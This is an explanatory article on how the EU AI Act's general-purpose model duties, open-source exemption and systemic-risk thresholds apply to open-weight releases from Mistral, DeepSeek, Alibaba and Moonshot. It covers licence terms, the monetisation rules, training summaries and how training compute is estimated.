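# How the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models apply to open-weight releases from Mistral and Chinese labs

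## What does the AI Act require of someone who publishes model weights?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it concerns AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, with stricter duties for riskier uses. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, the large trained models on which other companies build such products. It places duties on the developer who brings a model to the European market, regardless of how people later use the model.

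Mistral in France, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China, post models online for anyone to download for free. The AI Act covers free releases as well as paid ones. A developer who publishes a general-purpose model this way must at least have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Any further obligations depend on the licence, where the developer is based and how capable the model is.

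### Open weights and hosted models

A trained model is, in practice, a large file of numbers called parameters, most of which are weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model's output is good. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, whatever uses the licence allows. A company in Lyon with enough hardware can run the model on its own machines without telling the developer. It can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the company's own data.

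The weights of a hosted model stay on servers that the developer controls. Users send requests through a website, an app or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another) and receive only the output. The developer can log the requests, refuse a customer, add a filter or switch the model off. It can do none of this with a copy that someone has already downloaded. Many developers publish the weights and also sell access to a hosted version of the same model.

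EU legislators considered this difference when they amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). One recital discusses how providers should stop their systems from producing sexual images of people without their consent. According to the recital, providers that keep effective control, for instance through a web interface, could track and report misuse. If users bypass the safeguards, the provider's response need only be reasonable for the system in question, taking into account whether the system was released as open source. The recital concerns a ban on certain AI systems and does not directly affect Chapter V, but control over the weights also matters there. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), hereafter the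 Guidelines, treat it as a possible factor in deciding who has modified a model when a customer fine-tunes it through an API.

"Open-weight model" is an industry term that does not appear in the Act's list of definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The Act relaxes its rules for open releases only if they have a free and open-source licence as well as published parameters, so a developer can publish weights and still get no relief.

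### General-purpose models and their providers

Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream products. The definition applies regardless of how the developer places the model on the market, so it covers downloadable models as well as hosted services. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

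This is hard to apply to a particular model, and the European Commission therefore added a rule of thumb in the Guidelines. A model probably qualifies if two things are true:

- its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the single arithmetic steps in which engineers count training compute);
- it can generate text or speech, or can turn text into images or video.

The figure corresponds roughly to training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. That is small by present standards, and most commercial language models will exceed it. The threshold has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is outside the definition even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, because it does one narrow job. A model below the threshold is still covered if it can do a wide range of tasks.

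The duties fall on the "provider", which Article 3 defines as the person, company or public body that builds a general-purpose model, or commissions one, and puts it on the market under its own name or brand, "whether for payment or free of charge". According to the European Commission, if one company develops a model and uploads it to a repository hosted by another, the developer is the provider. Hugging Face, which runs the best-known repository of this kind, therefore does not become the provider of models that others upload. For a model built by a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, though the Commission would look at each case.

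### Why a free upload is a placing on the market

Giving model weights away can count as placing a model on the market under two linked definitions in Article 3, which is part of the Act's binding text. Placing on the market is the first "making available" of a model on the EU market. Making available means supplying the model for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anybody pays.

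Recital 97 of the Act lists direct download as one way to place a model on the market, alongside software libraries, APIs and physical copies. The European Commission's Guidelines give more specific examples, including a first upload to "a public catalogue, hub, or repository for direct download on the Union market" and a first release through a cloud service, in a mobile app or in a website chatbot. Only the first time a model is made available counts, so a developer that opened a European API in May and posted the same model's weights in July placed the model on the market in May.

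The Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A laboratory in Hangzhou that uploads weights to a public repository is subject to the same rules as one in Paris, except that it may also need a representative in the EU.

The meaning of "commercial activity" is more open to dispute. A company that gives away weights while selling hosted access, support or larger models will find it hard to call the upload non-commercial. A university group with nothing to sell has a better case. Article 3 does not define the phrase, and for the general concept the European Commission refers readers to its Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product law, and to case-by-case assessment. In a footnote to the Guidelines, the Commission explains that it changed its proposed compute threshold after a public consultation because its reference models below 10^23 FLOP came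 from academic groups and research non-profits, and were unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. This suggests the Commission has little interest in pursuing small research releases, but the footnote is only about where to set the threshold, and a non-profit that trains a much larger model could not rely on it much.

### The tiers of duty

The Act's duties are cumulative, so a provider outside the EU with a very capable model can be subject to every duty in the table below. The table follows the plain-language account in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and the last column shows the effect of the open-source exemption.

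| Who | What the provider must do | Does the open-source exemption lift the duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Every provider (Article 53) | Keep technical documentation for the AI Office; give documentation to companies that build on the model; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content | Documentation: yes. Copyright policy and summary: no |
| Providers outside the EU (Article 54) | Appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing the model on the market | Yes |
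| Providers of models with systemic risk (Articles 52 and 55) | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model and its infrastructure | No, and the provider also owes all the duties above |

A model with systemic risk is one whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold for a general-purpose model, and the Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will, which can be before training has finished.

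The technical file describes the model's architecture, training, testing, data, computing resources and energy consumption, and the provider hands it over only when the AI Office asks. The other set of documentation is for companies that put the model into their own products. It covers the model's purpose, its inputs and outputs, and how to integrate it, and the provider must offer it without waiting for a request. The training summary must follow a template from the AI Office. The legal text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page also requires providers to cooperate with the Commission and national authorities, even when the open-source exemption applies.

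The European Commission expects providers to keep the documentation current and apply the copyright policy for the model's whole life, including after release. It counts that life from the start of the large pre-training run, the first stage of training, which builds the model's general abilities. If the same developer later fine-tunes the model and releases a new version, the Commission regards this as the same model at a later stage. A separate test determines when someone else who fine-tunes the model becomes a provider.

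### The Code, the Guidelines and the AI Office

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code), written by independent experts, sets out measures in chapters on Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security. Signing it is voluntary. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* records that the Commission and the member states have accepted the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. A provider that does not sign must show by other adequate means that it meets the same duties.

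The Guidelines of 18 July 2025 set out how the European Commission interprets the Act's rules for general-purpose models. They do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. It has no separate legal identity under the Act, which treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. It can demand information, order corrective measures and impose fines.

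A provider can argue that its model falls outside the definition despite passing 10^23 FLOP, because that threshold appears only in the Guidelines, which have less legal force than the Act. A provider that claims to be out of scope because it charges nothing would be contradicting the Act itself. The 10^25 FLOP threshold is also in the Act, but the Act lets a provider contest the resulting classification with evidence about its particular model.

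Under the original Article 56, the Commission could have approved the Code through an implementing act, giving it general validity throughout the EU. The amended article, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the official amending provisions, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), no longer includes this power. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, monitors how well it works and publishes its view of the code's adequacy.

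### When the duties apply

Three dates matter for a developer who publishes weights:

- **2 August 2025:** the duties for general-purpose models began to apply.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission gained its powers to enforce them.
- **2 August 2027:** providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. A laboratory that uploaded a model in March 2025 has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance. If the same laboratory uploaded a model from a new pre-training run in October 2025, it owed a copyright policy and a training summary for that model from the day of the upload. If these are still missing, the AI Office has been able to act since August 2026.

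The European Commission applies the 2027 deadline to an older model throughout its lifecycle, which includes later versions by the same developer. So a version that a laboratory fine-tuned and released in 2026 from a base model it had placed on the market in 2024 would seem to keep the later deadline. To tell which rules apply today, one therefore has to know which pre-training run the weights come from, not just the date on the repository page. For old training runs, the Commission does not require providers to retrain a model or make it unlearn material where this is impossible, where information about the data no longer exists, or where recovering that information would be a disproportionate burden. The provider must disclose and justify such gaps in its copyright policy and training summary.

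The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, did not change these three dates. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which include CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The amending text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces makes no changes to Articles 51 to 55, which contain the duties in the table. The law firm WSGR told clients on 3 August 2026 that the postponement did not affect the enforcement powers that had begun the day before, and advised them to confirm the timetable separately for each of their models.

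## Which open releases are exempt, and from what?

The open-source exemption consists of two provisions. Article 53(2) exempts providers from writing documentation for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model. Article 54(6) (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) exempts non-EU providers from appointing a representative in the EU.

Both exemptions have the same conditions. The model's licence must be free and open-source and let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The provider must also publish the parameters, including the weights, and information on the model's architecture and how to use it. Neither exemption applies to a model with systemic risk, however open it is.

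Article 53(2) does not set up an application or approval process. A provider decides for itself whether it qualifies for the exemption, and if it is wrong, it will have lacked documentation that the Act required.

### What the licence has to allow

The European Commission's Guidelines do not count a licence as free and open-source under the Act if it withholds any one of the four rights. For example, if a licence lets people use and modify a model but not distribute it, the provider keeps all its duties.

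Access means that anyone can obtain the model without payment or other restrictions. A developer may still verify who is downloading it as a reasonable security measure, provided the check does not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin.

The licence must guarantee that the provider will not use its intellectual property rights to restrict use of the model or charge for it. Under the Guidelines, the licence may still require credit to the original developer, and may require anyone who passes the model on to do so under the same or comparable terms. Both conditions come from Recital 102 of the Act (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 102 Transparency obligations for general-purpose AI models under open-source license*). People must also be free to alter the model without payment or other restrictions.

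The Commission expects that someone who modifies a model can normally release the result under different terms, including closed commercial ones. It also accepts "share-alike" clauses, even though they prevent this, so permissive and share-alike licences both qualify. The law firm Slaughter and May reads the Guidelines the same way in *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*, and points out that they help people choosing a model as well as developers, since they show what a licence may contain.

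The Guidelines give these examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- a limit to non-commercial or research-only use;
- a ban on distributing the model or its components;
- a restriction that starts above a certain number of users, such as a duty to obtain a further licence;
- a requirement to obtain a separate commercial licence for specific uses.

Many developers also attach a list of forbidden uses, and the Guidelines are less consistent about these. One paragraph rules out any restriction on use beyond credit and share-alike terms, but a later one lets the developer add safety-oriented terms for applications that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Such terms must be proportionate to the risk, rest on objective criteria and not unfairly target particular users.

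A licence that forbids using the model to build weapons would probably still qualify for the exemption, but one that bars competitors from using it would not, because it excludes a group of users for reasons unrelated to safety. A long acceptable-use policy is harder to judge when it covers both real dangers and things the developer finds embarrassing, and the developer can rewrite it at will. The Guidelines give no example of such a policy, so a provider relying on one can't be sure it is exempt.

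### Does selling hosted access defeat the exemption?

The rule against monetisation comes from a recital, one of the numbered paragraphs in which EU legislators explain a law's purpose. Article 53(2) itself does not mention money, apart from the word "free". According to the European Commission's *Recital 103* page, components "provided against a price or otherwise monetised" should not benefit from the open-source exceptions. Technical support and other related services, including those sold through a software platform, can count as monetisation, but posting a model in an open repository does not in itself.

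Read literally, this could apply to almost every company that publishes weights. Mistral, for example, sells hosted access to its open-weight model Mistral Large 3 at a list price of $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). That is a paid service, sold through a platform and related to the model.

The European Commission reads the recital more narrowly. Under the Guidelines, paid services do not count as monetisation if they are optional and people can still use the model freely without them. The examples include support, plug-ins, update systems and premium versions of the model with extra features. A provider that hosts its model loses the exemption if its own platform is the only place to get the model and users must pay or see paid advertisements there. Selling hosted access should therefore not affect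 the exemption if anyone can download the same weights and run them elsewhere.

There are good arguments for the Commission's reading. The legislators wanted open models to support research and growth, and few companies could afford to train one if they couldn't sell anything connected with it. The reading also fits the article itself, under which the exemption depends on what the licence allows and what the provider has published. But the Guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, and a rival or a rightsholder could argue that the Commission's reading gives no effect to the recital's words about platforms.

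Selling a premium version does not remove the exemption for the open model. The premium version itself seems unlikely to meet Article 53(2), because its weights are not public. The Commission's view that all versions from one pre-training run are the same model complicates this, and the Guidelines do not address what happens when only some of those versions are open.

Several other arrangements do count as monetisation:

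- free use for academics with payment for commercial use, or for use above a certain scale;
- compulsory purchase of support, training or maintenance before anyone can get the model;
- paid technical services so bound up with the model that it would not work without them.

If people must provide personal data to get or use a model, the Guidelines also treat this like a charge, unless the provider uses the data strictly for the model's security and makes no commercial gain from it. A release could still qualify for the exemption if its download form asked for a name and email address to keep out abusers, but not if the sales department used the addresses. The Guidelines are stricter than the recital, which also allows personal data to be used to improve compatibility or interoperability.

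Both texts make an exception for transactions between microenterprises, which EU law defines as firms with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover or balance sheet. The exception will rarely help anyone who trains a general-purpose model, and it cannot help a provider whose customers include larger firms.

### What the provider has to publish

Uploading a file of weights with no explanation does not satisfy the last condition. The European Commission expects the published information to be clear and specific enough for people to actually obtain, run, modify and redistribute the model. At a minimum, the information on usage must cover:

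- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- its capabilities and limitations;
- what a developer needs in order to build it into a product, such as instructions, infrastructure and tools, with suitable settings where these matter.

Most of this normally goes in the model card, the page describing a model in a repository. A card with only benchmark scores and praise would not meet the condition because it leaves out the model's limitations. Although this condition is the easiest to meet, it is also the one most easily neglected, because people who download a popular model are unlikely to complain about a missing section.

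### The test applied to Mistral, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi

The table covers the licence only. Some of these models may lose the exemption for a different reason, namely systemic risk.

| Release | Licence | Restriction that matters | Does the licence qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 (March 2026); Devstral Small 2 and Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | Apache 2.0 | None | Yes |
| Devstral 2 (December 2025) | Modified MIT | No rights for companies with monthly revenue above $20 million | No |
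| Mistral Large 2 (July 2024) | Mistral Research License | Research and non-commercial use only | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | MIT | None | Yes |
| Qwen3 open-weight models (April 2025) | Apache 2.0 | None | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-72B (September 2024) | Qwen License | Separate licence needed above 100 million monthly users | No |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Modified MIT | Large commercial products must display the model's name | Probably |

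Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard software licences that let anyone use, change, sell and redistribute the material, and require little more than keeping the copyright and licence notices. Both easily meet the exemption's licence condition. Mistral chose Apache 2.0 for its recent small general-purpose model, Small 4 (Mistral AI, *Introducing Mistral Small 4*, 2026), and the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry lists the same licence for the much larger Large 3.

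Devstral 2, a coding model, is the most instructive example of a release that does not qualify for the exemption. Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) begins like the ordinary MIT text, by permitting any person to deal in the model "without restriction". Its second condition withdraws every right from anyone whose company or employer has global monthly revenue above $20 million, regardless of how much they use the model. A manufacturer with annual sales of $300 million, or $25 million a month, could not use the model under this licence even for one internal experiment.

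The software developer Simon Willison quotes a sentence in the licence that extends the limit to derivatives and combined works, including those from third parties. A start-up that fine-tunes Devstral 2 therefore cannot pass the result to a large customer under the same licence. The Decoder reported that companies above the limit have to buy a commercial licence or use Mistral's API.

Letting small companies use a model for free while charging large ones is very close to the dual licensing that the Guidelines treat as monetisation. The clause also denies some companies access that should be open to "anyone interested". Mistral could reply that the great majority of developers fall below the limit, but the Guidelines have no exception for licences open to most people.

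Mistral nevertheless calls both Devstral 2 and the smaller Devstral Small 2 "open-source and permissively licensed" in *Introducing* (2025), which announced them. The description has no legal effect. Under the exemption, Mistral needs only a copyright policy and a training summary for the small model. For the large one, it also needs both sets of documentation. Oddly, this gives companies building on the large, less open model a right to more information than those building on the small one.

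ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a Mistral model card that lists a "Modified MIT" licence for the later Mistral Medium 3.5. Whether that model qualifies for the exemption depends on what the modification is.

Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 has the same label but a much milder clause. If a commercial product has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, its maker must prominently display "Kimi K2" in the user interface, but nobody has to pay or ask permission. I expect this licence to qualify, though the point is arguable. The Guidelines disqualify restrictions that begin at a certain number of users, but their example is a duty to obtain another licence, and they expressly allow conditions that ensure attribution, as does Recital 102. However, a prominent label on a product's screen is more than the line in a licence file that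 attribution usually involves.

Licences differ within Alibaba's Qwen family, so each new release's licence needs to be checked. Alibaba released the open-weight Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0. The earlier Qwen2.5-72B required a company with more than 100 million monthly users to request a licence from Alibaba, which is almost word for word the Guidelines' example of a disqualifying term. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B had a research licence and is disqualified for the same reason as Mistral Large 2. Alibaba has until August 2027 to bring these older models into compliance.

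If a model's licence doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption, its developer has more documents to write. A Chinese company such as Alibaba must also appoint a representative in the EU, which Mistral doesn't have to do because it is French.

### How much work the exemption saves

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish much of the information it would otherwise have to document for other companies, which limits how much work the exemption saves. The provider does not have to supply the part about data, which the European Commission describes as the type and origin of the training, testing and validation data, and how the provider selected and cleaned it. It also has no continuing duty to keep a formal set of documents up to date.

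The exemption spares providers more work on the technical file for the AI Office, since little of its contents can be seen from the weights. Exempt providers don't have to prepare the file in advance, but the AI Office can still ask them for information.

### The copyright policy and the training summary

Even under the most permissive licence, a provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rightsholder has reserved that right. A newspaper can do so with a machine-readable notice on its website. Article 53 of the AI Act requires a provider's copyright policy to identify and respect these reservations, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". Releasing the model under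 an open licence does not excuse a developer that ignored a publisher's reservation, because the developer has no right to license the publisher's articles.

The Act requires a provider to "put in place" the copyright policy but to make the summary "publicly available". An outsider can therefore quickly check whether a summary exists, but the policy may be an internal document.

The Commission published its template for the summary in July 2025. In the first part, the provider gives general facts about itself and the model, along with the types and approximate amount of training data. The second part covers the sources of that data: public datasets, data licensed from others, material collected from websites, data from users, and synthetic data generated by other AI models. For websites, the provider lists the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content supplied, though smaller companies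 may list fewer. The last part describes how the provider dealt with copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

The template does not require a list of individual works. A novelist could learn from a summary that a developer used a certain collection of books or collected text from a certain website, but she would have to find out by other means whether her novel was included.

### Can a model be open source without its training data?

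Critics object that the Act applies the term "open source" to models that offer much less than open-source software does. Ordinary open-source software comes with source code from which people can rebuild the program, but open-weight models very often come without the materials needed to rebuild them. inno3, a French consultancy on open source, calls the Act's definition minimalist because it doesn't guarantee access to the training data or a practical way to reproduce the model. Mistral Large 3, for example, has an Apache 2.0 licence, yet the European Open Source AI Index found no information on the data used for either pre-training or fine-tuning.

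Recital 102 treats a model as highly transparent if its weights, architecture and usage information are public, and on that basis exempts the provider from further transparency duties. But Recital 104, as published on the European Commission's *Recital 104* page, states that an open release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information" about the training data or about compliance with copyright law, and gives this as the reason for keeping the summary and copyright policy requirements. So the legislators accepted that open weights leave a gap, and filled part of it with a separate duty instead of making disclosure of the data a condition of the exemption.

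Requiring every provider to publish a summary of its training content is a reasonable compromise for rightsholders, because a condition attached to the exemption would have reached only the developers who wanted to qualify. A summary also avoids a problem the recitals do not mention, since developers often have no right to republish the books, articles and web pages they trained a model on.

The objection still holds for researchers, who can't retrain a model from a list of domains or use the list to check whether a benchmark's questions were in the training data. The exemption also doesn't reward the few developers who publish their data. They must publish the same summary as every other developer, and they are excused from the same paperwork as a company that releases only the weights.

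inno3 also warns of "open washing", where companies advertise a model as open while its licence restricts what people can do with it. The Guidelines go some way to meet this complaint, because the restrictions that most often provoke it, such as non-commercial terms and user limits, cost the provider the exemption. They do not stop the company from using the words "open source" in its advertising.

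## When does an open model lose the exemption?

An open model loses the exemption when it is classified as having systemic risk, however permissive its licence. This is usually because its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, though the Commission can also designate individual models. By rough calculation, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest open Qwen3 model are well below that threshold, DeepSeek V4 is close to it, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro are probably above it.

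### The two routes to systemic-risk status

The first route depends on "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities. The capabilities themselves are judged with technical tools, indicators and benchmarks, which the Commission can specify in delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation.

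Suppose a lab trains a model that performs as well as the best in the world but uses only 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the compute threshold. Under the wording of Article 51, the model has high-impact capabilities and is automatically classed as a systemic-risk model. But according to a footnote in the European Commission's Guidelines, unless a delegated act adds other triggers, providers have to notify the Commission only when they reach the compute threshold or modify someone else's systemic-risk model so heavily that they become its provider. The lab therefore has no duty to notify the Commission, which would in practice have to designate the model by its own decision.

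That route is designation. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who support the AI Office. It must find that the model matches the most advanced ones in either capabilities or impact, judging by the criteria in Annex XIII. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the list:

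- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the dataset;
- the training compute, or a stand-in such as the cost, duration or energy use of training;
- the kinds of input and output, for instance text, images or biological sequences;
- benchmark results, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access;
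- the number of registered end-users.

Passing the 10,000 threshold creates a presumption only about reach, which is one of seven criteria. The Commission still has to make an overall assessment.

Both user counts also capture use of hosted models better than use of downloaded ones. A German manufacturer that calls DeepSeek's API has an account with DeepSeek, but one that downloads the weights from a repository and runs them on its own servers may never register. An open model could therefore be used across Europe yet have few registered users. Annex XIII does not stop the Commission from using other evidence of high reach. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has published an outside study of the subject, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025).

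### When the two weeks begin

The two-week notification period starts when a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP or when the provider learns that it will. The second trigger matters more in practice. Large training runs need months of planning and reserved computing time, so the European Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before the main pre-training run starts.

Suppose a lab plans in January to train a model with 104 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The usual formula, explained below, gives about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The lab's two weeks to notify start from that estimate, even if it does not intend to release anything until the autumn. In the notification, the lab must give the compute to two significant figures and describe how it calculated this, including any approximations.

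A lab whose estimate falls below the threshold must still track its actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life. Further training after release can push a model over the threshold, and the provider then has two weeks to report it.

### Contesting the classification

The provider may use its notification to argue against classification. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must show that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.

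The more promising argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The provider bears the burden of proof and should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's architecture and size, the amount of training data, and the training techniques. To succeed, the arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider has a better chance with a model trained using 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP than with one trained using 5 × 10^25.

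The Commission compares a model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, so the standard changes as the best models improve. A model that would have been at the frontier in 2025 can have a good case for keeping the exemption in 2027.

A provider can also concede the capabilities and argue that they create no systemic risk, but the Commission does not accept safeguards, whether planned or already in place, as a ground for exclusion. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits for software vulnerabilities and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. That work would count towards the duty to reduce systemic risks, but it would not take the model out of the systemic-risk class. Moonshot might reply that it removed a capability rather than adding a filter. The Guidelines do not address that distinction,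 and in any case a model can lose some of its hacking skill and remain among the most capable at everything else.

Filing arguments does not suspend any duties. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer either, so a lab that wants to publish its weights in the meantime must do so as the provider of a systemic-risk model. The dates work as follows:

| Event | When the provider owes the full duties |
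|---|---|
| The model passes 10^25 FLOP | From that moment |
| The Commission rejects the provider's arguments | From the moment the model passed the threshold, without a break |
| The Commission accepts them | Until the day it informs the provider |
| The provider fails to notify and the Commission designates the model | From the moment the model passed the threshold, with a possible fine |
| The Commission designates a model under Annex XIII | From the day it informs the provider |

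Acceptance should restore the open-source exemption if the licence and the published information still qualify. But the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially or its information proves seriously incomplete or wrong, and the Commission can later designate the model under Annex XIII.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months, and must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

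### Which duties come back, and why

Once an open model is classified as having systemic risk, the duties that the exemption had lifted apply again. The provider must prepare both sets of documentation under Article 53(1)(a) and (b) and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint an authorised representative under Article 54. It must also notify the Commission under Article 52(1) and meet the four duties in Article 55(1): evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests that try to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report incidents; and maintain cybersecurity. The Code details how a provider can meet these four duties. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required.

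The recitals justify the exemption on the grounds that open releases are already transparent. This reasoning does not extend to dangerous capabilities, because publishing a model's weights neither reveals whether it can help someone attack a power grid nor helps prevent such an attack.

Recital 112 gives a more practical reason in explaining early notification. Advance notice is especially important for models that a developer plans to release as open source, because complying with the Act may be harder after the release. This is the stronger of the two arguments, since the developer can't control copies that people have already downloaded.

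Neither reason fully explains why the requirement to provide documentation to downstream companies should return too. The public model card already has to cover capabilities, limitations and technical requirements, and a company building on an open model does not obviously need more information just because the model is stronger. The best argument for the requirement is that a product maker inherits the model's risks and so needs to know about its training data and testing as well.

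### How to count training compute

The Guidelines give two methods for estimating compute. A provider may use either, or any other method it believes is accurate to within 30 per cent.

The hardware method starts from the chips. Multiply the number of chips (N) by the time they ran in seconds (L), their peak speed in operations per second (H) and the average share of that speed actually used (U):

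C = N × L × H × U

The Guidelines include the example of an unnamed language model with a billion parameters, trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. The European Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second per chip and 50 per cent utilisation, which gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, reaching 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for a little over three weeks.

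The architecture method starts from the model and needs no knowledge of the hardware, so outsiders can use it. For an ordinary large language model, the approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in training. The six comes from the operations that each parameter takes part in for each token: about two when the model makes its prediction, and about four when the training program works out how to correct the parameters.

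The Guidelines give this version for "dense" models, in which every parameter is used for every token. Most of the large Chinese models are "mixtures of experts", which consist of many sub-networks and pass each token through only a few of them. The Guidelines' more general rule is to count the operations actually performed, so for these models P should be the number of active parameters, meaning those used for any one token.

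DeepSeek-V3 shows how much this matters. It has 671 billion parameters in total but only 37 billion active ones, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the threshold. Mistakenly using the total number of parameters would give 6 × 10^25, which is far above it.

### What goes into the total

The 10^25 threshold applies to *cumulative* compute, so providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used in stages separate from pre-training. For models without systemic risk, the European Commission uses a narrower measure that counts only the compute that directly updates the parameters, so the same model can have two correct compute figures.

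| Counts towards 10^25 FLOP | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-teaming that only diagnose the model |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including samples thrown away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing weights that went into the model, by merging or as a starting point | Training a larger "parent" model whose output teaches this one |
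| Any other compute that directly updates the parameters | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |
| | Research experiments whose only product is what people learn from them |

All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, so training with less precise numbers makes a run cheaper but does not reduce its FLOP count.

The rule on synthetic data also covers data that the lab discards. If a lab generates 100 answers and keeps the best 10 for training, it counts the compute for all 100.

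The annex to the Guidelines does not name reinforcement learning among the uses of compute that count, although it is now a large part of training. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The compute used to update the parameters clearly counts. The compute used to generate the attempts should count too, because they are in effect private synthetic data that contributes to the model's capabilities. Compute used to train a separate scoring model does not count.

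Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six more. By this rough estimate, a reinforcement-learning stage with a trillion tokens of attempts adds about 8 × 10^23 FLOP for a model with 104 billion active parameters. That is small compared with pre-training, but it would take a model from 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP to just over the threshold.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, can by contrast let a capable model keep the exemption. For example, a lab might spend 3 × 10^25 FLOP training a private parent model with 100 billion active parameters. It could then use the parent to generate 5 trillion tokens of training text, which would take about 10^24 FLOP, and train a dense 30-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, including that text, for another 3.6 × 10^24. The small model's total would be 4.6 × 10^24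 FLOP, because the parent's own training does not count. The lab could publish the small model and keep the exemption, although much of the model's ability may come from a training run that used three times the threshold.

The 30 per cent tolerance makes it uncertain whether a model near the threshold exceeds it. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could have a true figure of up to 1.04 × 10^25.

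### Why 70 billion parameters is the wrong test

*欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu about how the country's developers might respond to the Act, equates the 10^25 FLOP threshold with roughly 70 billion parameters or more. According to the article, the full systemic-risk duties apply to frontier models of that size even if they are open source.

The arithmetic does not support this. A dense model with 70 billion parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP only after

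10^25 ÷ (6 × 70 billion) ≈ 24 trillion tokens

Some developers do train on that much data. The Guidelines' examples include small models trained on 36 trillion tokens. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount would use 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the 10^25 threshold, but with 15 trillion tokens it would use only 6.3 × 10^24. The shorthand is even less accurate for mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V3 has more than nine times as many parameters as the supposed limit, but its training used a third of the threshold compute.

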